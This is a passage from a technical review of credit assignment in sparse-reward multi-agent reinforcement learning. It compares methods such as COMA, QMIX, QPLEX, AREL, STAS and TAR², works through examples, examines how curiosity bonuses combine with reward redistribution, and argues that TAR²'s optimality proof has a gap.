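Moving a late reward back to the step that earned it doesn't show which agents earned it. Suppose two robots meet on their plates while a third wanders in a corner. A method like RUDDER, given all three action histories, could move the reward back to step 100. But all three robots would then receive it, and learning would reinforce whatever the third robot happened to be doing.

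*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent's advantage into its own contribution and its teammates' contributions. The teammates' part acts as noise in the agent's update. If ten agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, nine tenths of the variance in each agent's learning signal comes from its teammates.

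### What would the team have earned without this agent?

Difference rewards compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had done something neutral while the others acted as they did:

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, **a**₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here R is the team reward, **a**₋ᵢ denotes the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is a neutral action, such as staying away. In the two-plate example without the delay, the team earns 1 when both robots are on their plates. If either had stayed away, the team would have earned 0, so each robot receives 1 − 0 = 1. The wandering third robot receives 1 − 1 = 0.

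The two difference rewards add up to 2, although the team earned only 1. This does no harm because an agent's own action doesn't affect the term that the formula subtracts, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's reward. The drawback is that the algorithm needs the reward for a situation that didn't occur, which requires either a formula for the reward or a simulator that can replay the step.

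COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) replaces the simulator with a learned critic. Its critic estimates Q(s, **a**), the team's expected return for a joint action, and the advantage of agent i is, as She, Gupta and Kochenderfer (2022) in *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* write it out,

Aᵢ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πᵢ(a′|τᵢ) Q(s, **a**₋ᵢ, a′)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ the agent could have taken, each weighted by the probability that its policy would take it, while its teammates' actions stay the same. Suppose one robot is on its plate, and a second steps onto its own with probability 0.2 and otherwise misses the chance. Success is worth 0.67, so the average is 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13. Stepping onto the plate has an advantage of 0.54, and every other move has an advantage of −0.13. If the first robot is nowhere near its plate, all the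 second robot's Q-values are equal and none of its moves gets any credit.

COMA can also give an agent a negative score when the team does well. In the foraging example from the first section, one agent walked away from an item while its partner collected another. The team earned 1, but it would have earned 2 if both agents had collected. If the first agent was equally likely to collect or walk away, the average team reward over its two actions is 1.5, so walking away scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

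These numbers are only as good as the critic, which has to learn from the same rare and late rewards. She and colleagues found that COMA did poorly when the reward came only at the end of an episode, and suggest that its critic learned early on to predict zero everywhere. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) say in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that COMA's critic also becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents.

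### Shares that add up to the reward

Shapley values, a concept from game theory, divide the reward so that the shares add up to exactly what the team earned. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time. Each agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can earn, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over every order in which the agents could join. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *STAS*, give the formula:

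φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

C is a coalition, meaning any group of agents that doesn't include agent i, v(C) is what that coalition can earn, and n is the number of agents. Two robots can join in two orders. In each order, the first robot adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each robot's average contribution is one half.

| Way of dividing a reward of 1 | Robot on first plate | Robot on second plate | Wandering robot |
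|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference rewards | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its Shapley value doesn't always do what is best for the team, even though the shares look fairer. Suppose two robots move boxes through a narrow door, and the second robot alone moves 4 boxes an hour. If the first robot also carries boxes, it would move 4 alone, but the two get in each other's way and together move only 6. If the first robot holds the door instead, it would move none alone, but the pair moves 8. The first robot's Shapley value is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for carrying and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for holding the door, so it would carry, which is worse for the team. Its difference reward, compared with being absent, is 2 for carrying and 4 for holding the door, so it would hold the door.

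Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added agent, from 1,024 for ten agents to over a million for twenty. The algorithm also has to estimate what each coalition would have earned, even though only the full team ever acted.

### Dividing the value function

Value factorisation trains a combination, Q_tot, of the agents' own Q-values, Qᵢ, to predict the team's return, without dividing the reward among them. Under the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, the joint action with the highest Q_tot must consist of each agent's highest-Qᵢ action. This lets each agent act alone after training. It also reduces the computation needed for training. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, but finding each agent's best action requires comparing only 50 values.

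VDN (value decomposition networks) satisfies the condition by adding the Q-values up:

Q_tot = Σᵢ Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ)

QMIX uses a small neural network to combine the agents' individual values, Qᵢ, into a team value, Q_tot. The network's weights cannot be negative, so Q_tot never falls when one agent's Qᵢ rises. Other networks generate these weights from the global state, so the way the values combine can change with the state. The agents don't need any of these networks after training. On the StarCraft challenge, Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX did significantly better than VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning.

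An example in the QMIX paper shows what the extra flexibility allows. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ, and 8 if both choose B. VDN adds one value from each agent, so the two matching outcomes must have the same total as the two mixed ones. Here the totals are 8 and 2, so VDN cannot represent the game. QMIX can, because B is never worse than A for either agent, whatever the other chooses. The two-plate example without the delay has the same form, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

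Rashid and colleagues note that each Qᵢ is strictly a utility, not an estimate of expected return. A robot's Qᵢ is therefore useful for choosing its actions but doesn't measure its share of the reward. QMIX also can't always represent the true team value when agents see only part of the state, because an agent may be unable to distinguish two situations that call for different actions.

### When the best action depends on a partner

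QMIX fails more seriously if the team gets a reward of −1 when only one robot is on its plate. Suppose both robots decide at the same moment whether to step onto their plates. Stepping on lowers the reward from 0 to −1 if the partner stays off, but raises it from −1 to 1 if the partner steps on. QMIX cannot represent this game because it must give one of the two actions the higher Qᵢ. If stepping on has the higher Qᵢ, Q_tot can't be lower for one robot on its plate than for none, though the true values are −1 and 0. If staying off has the higher Qᵢ, Q_tot can't be higher for two robots on their plates than for one, though the true values are 1 and −1.

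*QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, acknowledges that this happens whenever an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. *QGNN* (2022) describes a game with the same structure and notes that an agent's value could depend on its partner's choice if the agent had non-local information about that choice.

An imperfect value function can still lead to the right actions, as *MAVEN* (2019) emphasises. In this game, the outcome depends on how often the robots try their plates. The table gives the closest fit, by squared error, that QMIX's constraint allows:

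| Outcome | True reward | Fit if each robot steps on half the time | Fit if each robot steps on 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on their plates | 1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| One alone on its plate | −1 | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| Neither on a plate | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

If each robot steps on half the time, QMIX values the best outcome correctly and the robots learn to meet. If each robot steps on only 1% of the time, a robot that does so is nearly always alone, and the closest fit teaches both robots to stay away. The learned behavior switches when each robot steps on about a quarter of the time. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives a similar example in which the best joint action is worth 8 and QMIX values it at −12. It shows that the constraint causes the error, and that neither more computing power nor more exploration would remove it.

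QPLEX removes the restriction without giving up the matching condition. *QPLEX* (2020) states the condition in terms of advantages, and the method multiplies each agent's advantage by a positive weight λᵢ that may depend on the whole joint action:

Q_tot = Σᵢ Vᵢ(**τ**) + Σᵢ λᵢ(**τ**, **a**) Aᵢ(**τ**, aᵢ)

Here **τ** is all the agents' action histories. An agent's advantage is 0 for its best action and negative for the rest, so no choice of positive weights can change which joint action is best. For the two plates, let the two values Vᵢ add up to 1, and let each robot have an advantage of 0 for stepping on and −1 for staying off. If one robot stays off, a weight of 2 gives 1 − 2 = −1. If both stay off, weights of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The formula therefore reproduces all the true rewards exactly.

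*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that QPLEX can represent every Q-function that satisfies the matching condition. It still has to learn the right one, which requires trying the best joint action at some point. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) studies a simpler change, allowing QMIX's weights to be negative. The combined value can then take any form, but the design no longer guarantees that the agents' separate choices together form the best joint action.

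VDN, QMIX and QPLEX don't help much with a late reward. They learn from the reward at each step plus the estimated value of the next step, so credit for a reward that arrives 40 steps late still moves back one step at a time.

### Reading the whole team's history

Other methods divide the reward among agents and time steps jointly. They train a network on finished episodes to predict the return from all agents' action histories, then use parts of that prediction as rewards. The combined histories show when both robots were on their plates, which one robot's history alone does not.

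The networks rely on attention. An attention layer takes a set of vectors and replaces each with a weighted average of the set, where the weights add up to 1 and the network learns which vectors deserve large ones. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it in two directions in a method called AREL:

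1. Encode what each agent observes at each step as a vector, and add a marker for the step number.
2. Apply attention over time. Each agent's vector at step t becomes an average of its own vectors up to step t, and a mask hides the later ones.
3. Apply attention over agents. At each step, each agent's vector becomes an average of all the agents' vectors at that step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then add up the agents' outputs at each step and turn the sum into one predicted reward, r̂ₜ.

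The training loss is

(1/T) (Σₜ r̂ₜ − R)² + ω · variance of r̂ₜ over the episode

where R is the return and T the length of the episode. The squared error makes the predicted rewards add up to the return. As with the return decomposition methods of the last section, many sets of rewards fit equally well, so the variance term favours those that are spread out. It can't make them all equal, because a state that occurs in both good and bad episodes can't receive the average reward of each.

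The variance term has a drawback in the two-plate example. The network could assign the whole reward of 1 to step 100, when the robots meet. But its prediction at any later step can also take the meeting into account, so it could instead assign 1/41 to each of the 41 steps from 100 to 140. Both fit the return perfectly, but the variance term favors the spread-out version, which has much lower variance. The robots' shuffling after the meeting would then still receive some of the credit.

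AREL also assumes that agents of the same kind are interchangeable. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two agents that must press two buttons at once to open a door, where either agent can press either button. This assumption lets the network learn from less experience, but it would be wrong for robots that each have their own plate. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving the network a label for each group of agents, which would fix this.

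AREL gives every agent the same reward r̂ₜ. Its attention over agents helps the network predict which steps were important, but a wandering robot still receives as much as the robots on their plates.

### A separate reward for each agent at each step

Agent-Time Attention, the method of She and colleagues, predicts a return for each agent at every step and pays the change in the prediction, as RUDDER does for a single agent:

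r̃ᵢₜ = R̂ᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − R̂ᵢₜ

The environment provides only a team return to compare these predictions with, so the network combines the agents' features into a single team prediction. The loss weighs the error of the team prediction against the errors of the individual ones. She and colleagues use this weight, λ, to balance the laziness that shared rewards tend to cause in agents against the selfishness that individual rewards tend to cause.

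STAS, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses attention over agents to approximate Shapley values. For each agent at each step, it draws a random coalition of teammates, hides everyone else from the attention layer, and treats the output as the agent's marginal contribution to that coalition. Averaging over a few coalitions gives the agent's reward, Φ̂ᵢₜ. The loss is

(R − Σₜ Σᵢ Φ̂ᵢₜ)²

The loss constrains only the total. The training data do not show what a smaller coalition would have earned, because no smaller coalition ever played. The outputs have the form of Shapley values, but they are therefore not guaranteed to be close to the true ones.

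TAR² (temporal-agent reward redistribution), which Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TAR²*, builds on both AREL and STAS. It pays each agent a fraction of the actual return:

rᵢₜ = wᵢₜ · wₜ · R

The weight wₜ is the share of the return that goes to step t, and wᵢₜ is the share of that step's reward that goes to agent i. No weight is negative. The weights wₜ add up to 1 over time, and the weights wᵢₜ add up to 1 over agents at each step. If the network gives step 100 a weight of 0.8 and divides it equally between the two robots, each receives 0.4 of the return at that step.

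TAR² differs from its predecessors in two other ways. Its network receives information about how the episode ended, so it can evaluate a step by its actual outcome, as in hindsight credit assignment. An added module also learns to predict each agent's actions from the network's internal features, much like ICM's inverse model. This pushes the features to encode which agent took which action.

TAR² gives each agent a fraction of the team reward R at each time step, so when R is zero, every agent gets zero throughout the episode. RUDDER can credit good moves and penalize bad ones even in such an episode.

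| Method | Who is paid | What ties the payments to the return |
|---|---|---|
| AREL | All agents alike, at each step | Squared error |
| Agent-Time Attention | Each agent, at each step | Squared error on predicted returns |
| STAS | Each agent, at each step | Squared error |
| TAR² | Each agent, at each step | Exact, because the weights add up to 1 |

### What the experiments found

Redistribution helped greatly when the reward came at the end. Xiao and colleagues tested AREL on three tasks from the particle environments with 3, 6 and 15 agents, and on three StarCraft maps, with five runs each. AREL had the highest rewards on the particle tasks with 15 agents, while the learning algorithm failed both on its own and with RUDDER. On StarCraft, AREL won most often on two maps, and on the third it matched an attention method that ignores differences between agents. Mixing the redistributed reward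 with the original one, in a ratio of one to one or four to one, worked best on the one map where they examined this. The redistributed reward alone gave a win rate about 10% lower.

TAR² did better than AREL, STAS and uniform credit in all six of Kapoor and colleagues' scenarios, three in SMACLite and three in Google Research Football. In the football scenarios, agents trained with TAR² matched or beat agents that received the original dense rewards, which suggests that TAR² removed most of the harm from delaying rewards. The comparison with STAS and AREL somewhat favours TAR², because its search for good settings also covered the policy's learning rate and exploration bonus, while the searches listed for the other two did not.

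The evidence is mixed on whether attention over agents is necessary. When Xiao and colleagues replaced it with equal weights, AREL's final reward in a chase task fell from 1,325 to 1,167 with 15 predators and from 57 to 47 with three, and it also fell on the other tasks. She and colleagues found that a plain average did as well as or slightly better than attention in a grid task with three agents. They suspect that small teams don't need attention, but AREL benefited from it even with three predators.

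Several other design choices made a clear difference:

- **Spread.** AREL did much worse when the variance term was absent, very weak or very strong. Replacing the term with a penalty that favours concentrated rewards also lowered the agents' rewards significantly.
- **Early predictions.** Agent-Time Attention needed to train on predictions at every step. Training only on the prediction at the end gave worse results.
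- **Coalitions.** STAS was worst and least stable with one random coalition per agent, and three were nearly as good as five.
- **Normalisation.** TAR² became unstable when the weights did not have to add up to 1. Kapoor and colleagues blame the unbounded predictions of AREL and STAS for some of their failures, including sudden collapses by AREL in football.
- **Final outcome.** TAR² did significantly worse when its network could not see how the episode ended.

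Chen and colleagues also checked directly whether credit went to the right agents. In a chase with three predators, they measured the correlation between each predator's credit and its closeness to the prey over 1,000 episodes. It was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for SQDDPG (an earlier method that learns Shapley values), almost zero for COMA and −0.16 for QMIX. The STAS correlation is modest, and closeness is an imperfect measure of contribution because a predator that blocks an escape route from a distance also helps.

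Individual rewards can teach different behaviour from shared ones. She et al. placed two agents on a line of 13 cells with one coin, which was worth 0.25 to the team if one agent reached it and 1 if both arrived together. The team received its whole reward after 200 steps. Midway through training, agents whose team reward was divided only across time steps each collected coins in their own half of the line, while agents with individual rewards moved around together. Both groups reached similar returns, but the agents with individual rewards reached them sooner.

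The larger tests are weaker evidence about cooperation because one agent could earn the reward for everybody. The tasks involved rooms, a key and a door, and a coin was worth the same however many agents reached it. Agent-Time Attention did best on most of these tasks but poorly with two agents and three rooms.

### Withheld rewards

Most of these experiments create a delay by withholding rewards that the agents would normally receive. In the SMACLite battles that Kapoor and colleagues use, the environment adds up rewards for damaging and killing enemies and gives the team the total at the end. Their football drills do the same with rewards for scoring and for moving the ball towards the goal. Xiao and colleagues add up distances to landmarks or prey, and Chen and colleagues also use particle tasks whose rewards arrive at the end. The total therefore differs in nearly every episode, and even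 an unskilled team gets useful information from its first attempts.

These tests measure how well a method copes with delayed rewards, not whether it can find rare ones. Xiao and colleagues state that AREL adds no exploration ability to the algorithm it works with. They compared it with the exploration method from *MAVEN* on a StarCraft map where the reward came only at the end of each episode, and AREL won more battles. They conclude that redistributing an episodic reward can help more than exploring strategically. That conclusion is sound for this kind of reward, but the test gave the exploration method little to discover.

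The Alice & Bob task, which Chen and colleagues designed, comes closer to the two plates. Two agents start locked in separate rooms. Alice must touch a key that opens Bob's room, and Bob must then find the key that opens hers before they can reach a treasure worth 200. The only other reward is a penalty of 0.2 for hitting a wall, and the agents receive all rewards at the end of the episode. After 30,000 training episodes, STAS reached the treasure in about 90% of episodes. SQDDPG reached 65% much later, and COMA never reached the treasure.

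The agents must have first found the treasure by chance, so the task was small enough for ordinary random exploration. The comparison also included no method that redistributes rewards over time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the reward between Alice and Bob.

### Does TAR² preserve the best policy?

Kapoor and colleagues claim that TAR² leaves the optimal policies unchanged and that each agent's policy gradient keeps its direction. These would be strong guarantees, since AREL's applies only to rewards that the whole team shares. (Xiao and colleagues prove that if the redistributed rewards add up to the original return in every episode, the best joint policies stay the same. As with RUDDER, this requires perfect predictions and no discounting.)

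The claim fails if an agent's share of the return can differ between episodes. Suppose one robot chooses between two plans for the team, and TAR² divides the rewards like this:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Team's return | 10 | 12 |
| Share of the robot that chooses | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Its payment | 9 | 6 |
| Its payment plus the original return | 19 | 18 |

The team prefers plan B, but the robot earns more from plan A. The last row is there because the proof assumes each agent receives its share in addition to the original reward, while the published algorithm trains the agents on the shares alone. The robot prefers plan A whether or not the original reward is added.

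No assumption in the paper excludes this example. The weights can be 0.9 and 0.1 at every step of plan A and 0.5 and 0.5 at every step of plan B, since each pair adds up to 1 as required. The paper's main assumption is that an agent's reward at each step depends on its own history and action and on how the episode ended. The two plans have different histories and endings, so they can have different shares. Training doesn't exclude the example either, because the loss depends only on the total over all agents, which is the same for any split of 10 and 12.

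The proof of optimality tries to write each payment as a change in potential, so that it counts as potential-based shaping. For agent i it defines the potential at step t as

φᵢ(sₜ) = R(τ) · (sum of the agent's weights up to step t)

where R(τ) is the return of the whole episode τ. The shaping theorem, which the same paper quotes, requires a potential that depends only on the state. This one depends on the final return and on weights that the network computes after seeing how the episode ended. A robot on its plate at step 100 would have one potential if the team went on to succeed and another if it failed. Shares that depend on the final state therefore do not fit the theorem.

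The cancellation that makes ordinary shaping safe also fails, because it works only if the designer can set the last potential of an episode to zero. Here the last potential is the agent's whole share of the return, which its behaviour affects. Setting it to zero would take back everything the agent had received.

The proof about gradients has a related gap. It shows that agent k's total payment in an episode is δ(τ) · R(τ), where δ(τ) is its total share and lies between 0 and 1. The conclusion that the gradient changes only in size depends on replacing δ(τ), which varies between episodes, with a constant δₖ. But multiplying the gradient terms of different episodes by different positive numbers can reverse the direction of their average. If the robot above chooses plan A with probability p, the team's expected return is 10p + 12(1 − p), which falls as p rises. The robot's expected payment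 is 9p + 6(1 − p), which rises with p, so its gradient points towards plan A instead of plan B.

The guarantee would hold if each agent's total share were the same in every episode, because every agent would then maximise a fixed fraction of the team's return. But a fixed share can't reward an agent more in the episodes where it contributes more, which is the purpose of dividing the reward among agents. The 2024 paper also claims, more narrowly, that some class of redistributions is equivalent to potential-based shaping. That may well be true, but TAR²'s training doesn't constrain its weights to such a class.

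This is consistent with the good experimental results, since a method can work well without a guarantee, and the learned shares may not vary enough to cause trouble in those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues warn that rewarding agents for their individual contributions "can induce greediness", though they are describing one of their comparison methods. STAS and Agent-Time Attention run the same risk, but neither is claimed to preserve the best policy.

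Individual credit can be guaranteed to leave the average policy update unchanged if it is measured against a baseline that the agent's action doesn't affect. COMA's average over alternative actions is such a baseline, so with an accurate critic, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses the same principle to divide a return among the time steps of a single agent. It proves that weighting each action by its own credit gives, on average, the same policy gradient as weighting every action by the final outcome. The proof requires a baseline outcome that is independent of the action given the state. TAR²'s shares have no such baseline, and an agent's credit can depend on how it influences the network's division of the reward.

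## Can curiosity and credit assignment work together?

Credit assignment has no reward to divide until some episode succeeds. Without a success, even RUDDER learns to predict a return of zero at every step. Curiosity can bring a team to its first reward, but it gives the team no reason to repeat what it did once the novelty has worn off. The curiosity bonus is also a reward, so the learning algorithm has to credit it to the right agent and step.

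### The two plates from start to finish

Suppose the robots earn a count bonus of 0.05/√N for their joint position, and each episode lasts 140 steps. At best, they visit all 10,000 joint positions without repeating one, which takes about 71 episodes. They meet on the plates in one of those episodes, and the extrinsic return is zero in all the others.

The bonus arrives immediately, so there is no delay to trace, but both robots receive it even if only one of them explores. A difference reward would correct this. If the explorer had stayed where it was, the pair would have been in the same joint position a second time and received a bonus of 0.035. The explorer's contribution is therefore 0.05 − 0.035 = 0.015, and the idle robot's is zero.

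After the first success, the redistribution network has one successful episode and about 70 failures. Because the robots explored so thoroughly, none of the joint positions in the successful episode occurred in any failure, so each of them explains the reward equally well. A second success would probably rule out nearly all of them except the plates. But the bonus doesn't give the robots extra reason to return to the plates, because a second visit there earns 0.035, the same as a second visit anywhere else. An episodic memory like EMC's would help.

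The two methods can also interfere. An episode full of new joint positions yields 140 × 0.05 = 7 in bonuses, while meeting on the plates yields a reward of 1. A redistribution network trained to predict the sum of bonuses and reward would mostly learn to predict novelty, so it should learn from the extrinsic return alone.

### Learning the bonus from the team reward

Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, combined a bonus with agent credit assignment by letting each agent's bonus be something the algorithm learns. Each agent has its own reward network, with parameters ηᵢ, and its own critic, which estimates the return from the team reward and the agent's bonus together. Training has two levels:

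1. Update agent i's policy with its own critic, which changes the policy's parameters from θᵢ to θᵢ′.
2. Work out how the team's extrinsic return J would change with θᵢ′, and adjust the bonus in the direction that raises it:

∂J/∂ηᵢ = ∂J/∂θᵢ′ · ∂θᵢ′/∂ηᵢ

If giving a robot a bonus for standing on its plate leads to a policy that earns the team more reward, that bonus increases. The bonus network learns only from the team reward, so its bonuses should stay aligned with the task, whereas a novelty bonus may not.

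LIIR can't find the first reward, because the first factor in the formula, ∂J/∂θᵢ′, is zero while every episode returns zero, and so the bonus networks don't change. Du and colleagues tested LIIR on StarCraft battles, where the standard reward is dense, and report that it compares well with other leading methods. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) builds on the same idea and also reports gains on StarCraft. It uses an attention network to set each agent's bonus and a second network to combine that bonus with the team reward non-linearly.

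LIIR extends a single-agent method from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). That method improved learning in all 15 Atari games tried and in four of five robot tasks with rewards delayed by 20 steps. These tasks give the agent rewards to learn from, even if late.

Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, tested whether an exploration bonus could supply the early rewards that a learned bonus needs. They used PPO to train agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of the extrinsic reward, a learned bonus and an RND exploration bonus, with weights that add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights using three runs per setting, then ran each method ten more times.

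PPO with both RND and the learned bonus scored highest. It beat PPO without a bonus (p = 0.013) and PPO with only the learned bonus (p = 0.011), which did about as well as plain PPO. The comparison with RND alone matters most for the hypothesis because it shows whether the learned bonus helped once the agents were exploring. The p-value there was 0.061, which is suggestive but weak evidence that it did.

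The best weights were 0.495 for the extrinsic reward, 0.495 for RND and only 0.01 for the learned bonus, so RND may have provided most of the benefit. The study doesn't examine what the learned bonus came to reward, so it can't show that exploration helped the learned bonus start learning. Hanabi is also a mild test of learning from rare rewards, because the team scores a point for every card it plays correctly.

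### Exploring only what an agent can affect

*Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2025) uses one measurement for both credit assignment and exploration. Its method, Influence Scope of Agents (ISA), treats the state as a list of variables, such as positions and health. Before training, one agent at a time acts at random while its teammates hold their actions fixed. For each action, the algorithm estimates the mutual information between taking that action and the change in each variable. If the estimate exceeds 0.3, the variable is in the action's influence scope.

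For example, suppose a robot on the grid chooses among five moves at random. Ignoring the walls, knowing whether it moved right gives 0.50 nats of information about the change in its horizontal position. It gives 0.12 nats about the change in its vertical position, because a robot that moved right didn't move up or down, and none about its partner's position. The threshold therefore assigns "move right" to the horizontal position alone. Han and colleagues found that any threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 identified almost all actions correctly.

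An agent's scope is everything that any of its actions can affect. ISA splits it into the variables that all agents can affect, such as an enemy's health, and the rest, such as the agent's own position. Training then has two stages:

- **Exploration.** Agents earn count bonuses for new values of the variables in their scope. An agent shares in the bonus for common variables only if its current action can affect them.
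- **Learning the task.** After the first success, ISA stores the final state as a goal. A new set of policies learns from a reward for moving closer to that goal, and the same rule decides who gets credit for the common variables. The task's own reward still counts too.

In a battle with eight units per side, an agent that is walking while its teammates shoot gets no credit for the enemies' falling health. The rule is easy to inspect but crude. It assigns credit based on what an action can usually affect, so an agent whose shots have no effect still gets credit, while one that lures an enemy into range doesn't.

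The StarCraft tests gave a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and no other rewards. Independent PPO, QMIX and COMA failed to learn, and ISA did better than HMASD, the strongest competing method. On a map with two units against one, ISA finished 56% ahead of the best competing method after 1.6 million steps, including the steps it spent measuring influence and exploring. Each result comes from five runs.

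Han and colleagues also removed parts of the method on that map. The team learned nothing when counts covered the whole state instead of each agent's scope. Removing the credit rule from the exploration stage delayed the team's first win, and removing it from the second stage made learning unstable. This is direct evidence that credit assignment helps agents learn from a curiosity bonus as well as from the task reward.

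In the two-plate task, neither robot can affect the other's position, so there are no common variables. Each robot also counts only its own cells, which doesn't reward new combinations of cells. The particle tasks in the paper avoid these problems because two of them reward each landmark or lock separately, and the third has a target that all agents can shoot.

The second gap is the delay. If the reward came immediately, the stored goal would show both robots on their plates, and each would earn credit for every step towards its own. With a delay of 40 steps, the stored goal shows wherever the robots had wandered when the reward arrived, and ISA would train them to go there. Even without a delay, the goal would include details irrelevant to winning, because in these experiments it comes from a single success.

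### Passing the task's signal back through the explorers

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, keep the bonus and the task reward apart in a different way, for a single agent. They first prove that the ordinary policy gradient fades as rewards get rarer. Its size is at most

ε · R_max · κ / (1 − γ)

where ε is the probability of a reward at any step, R_max is the largest reward, and κ limits how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. For two wandering robots treated as one agent, ε is 1/10,000, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.01κ. If every step could pay a reward of 1, it would be 100κ.

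Their method, IRPO, replaces this gradient with one from policies that are more likely to reach the reward:

1. Make several copies of the base policy, one for each bonus.
2. Train each copy on its own bonus for a few updates (five in the main experiments).
3. Let the trained copies act, and compute the gradient of each one's extrinsic return.
4. Use the chain rule to work out how a change in the base policy would have changed each trained copy, and pass the gradient back through those updates.
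5. Average the results, with more weight on copies that earned more extrinsic reward, and update the base policy.

The base policy ends up as a good starting point for exploration, but it may perform badly itself. Cho and Tran give an example with a two-parameter policy, where the extrinsic return is highest at (0, 0) and the bonus is highest at (0, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the base policy would settle at about (0, 4.1), from which five updates towards the bonus lead to (0, 0). The finished agent therefore uses the trained copy rather than the base policy.

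In tests with ten runs per method, IRPO reached the highest final performance in seven of nine navigation and robot tasks and tied with one or two other methods in the remaining two. Its bonuses reward the agent for spreading out across the environment. Adding an RND-style bonus to the reward hardly improved on PPO in the mazes with discrete moves, and failed completely on a robot-arm task where IRPO did well. Replacing IRPO's bonuses with random ones made it worse in one maze and less consistent in another, though it still beat a hierarchical method that used the same random bonuses. IRPO explored too little with two updates per copy, while using ten took more experience without improving the result.

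If no copy reaches a reward, all the gradients in step 3 are zero and the base policy doesn't change. IRPO makes better use of rare successes but still needs its bonuses to produce one. A team version would also have to decide which explorers to try together. With four bonuses each, two robots have 16 possible combinations and six have 4,096.

### Steps that are necessary but never pay

Some tasks give a reward only after several steps that each require cooperation. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines this problem using bottlenecks, the smallest sets of transitions that cut every route from the start to the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions gives a reward.

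The test is the Laser Learning Environment, a grid where four agents must reach the exits. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but any agent that walks into a laser of another colour dies. The team earns 1 for each gem collected and each agent that exits, loses 1 for a death, and earns nothing for getting past a laser.

Five methods trained on this map for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, look for useful subgoals and reward agents for reaching them, but they did no better than VDN. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for crossing each laser, all five methods completed the task. MASER and HAVEN choose their subgoals using learned estimates of return, so they probably failed because crossing a laser doesn't look valuable until the agents have earned a reward on the far side.

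A redistribution method would face the same difficulty. If the team collects the gems on the near side and never crosses, every return it divides comes from those gems, so blocking a laser gets no credit. The network might even learn to penalise going near lasers, because agents die there. A novelty bonus could encourage crossing, since the far side is new, but it would reward the agent that crosses and not the one that blocks the laser. The blocking agent needs a bonus for the team's novelty, or for its influence on where its teammates can go. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested neither curiosity bonuses nor redistribution, so these are predictions.

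In one experiment, VDN agents received the added reward between zero and four steps after crossing, with 30 runs per setting. The sooner the reward came, the better the final policy, although the number of rewards was the same. Four steps is a short delay compared with the 40 steps in the example with two plates. One-step learning methods like VDN pass credit back slowly, so a bonus for a necessary action works best when it comes immediately.

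The same paper shows that the share of transitions that are rewarded is a poor guide to difficulty. In a small maze, three of the 101 possible transitions led to the goal and were rewarded. Removing four unrewarded transitions raised the rewarded share from 2.97% to 3.09%, but agents moving at random reached the goal less often because the removed transitions had been useful routes.

### Giving the team a goal instead of a reward

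A designer can avoid both bonuses and redistribution by showing the agents the state they should reach. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, train agents this way with a method called independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL). One network φ encodes an agent's observation and action as a list of numbers, and another, ψ, encodes a goal for the whole team. The critic is the negative distance between them:

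f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

The critic is trained to place each observation and action close to a state that the team reached later in the episode, and far from states drawn at random. Every episode therefore counts as a successful example of reaching the states the team visited, an idea known as hindsight relabelling. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic places close to the goal the designer set, even if the team has never reached it.

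For StarCraft battles, the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. The other methods received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing else. These are the best win rates reached during training, averaged over five runs:

| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 against 5, mixed units | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 against 8 | 84% | 0% | 0% |
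| 3 against 5 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 against 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

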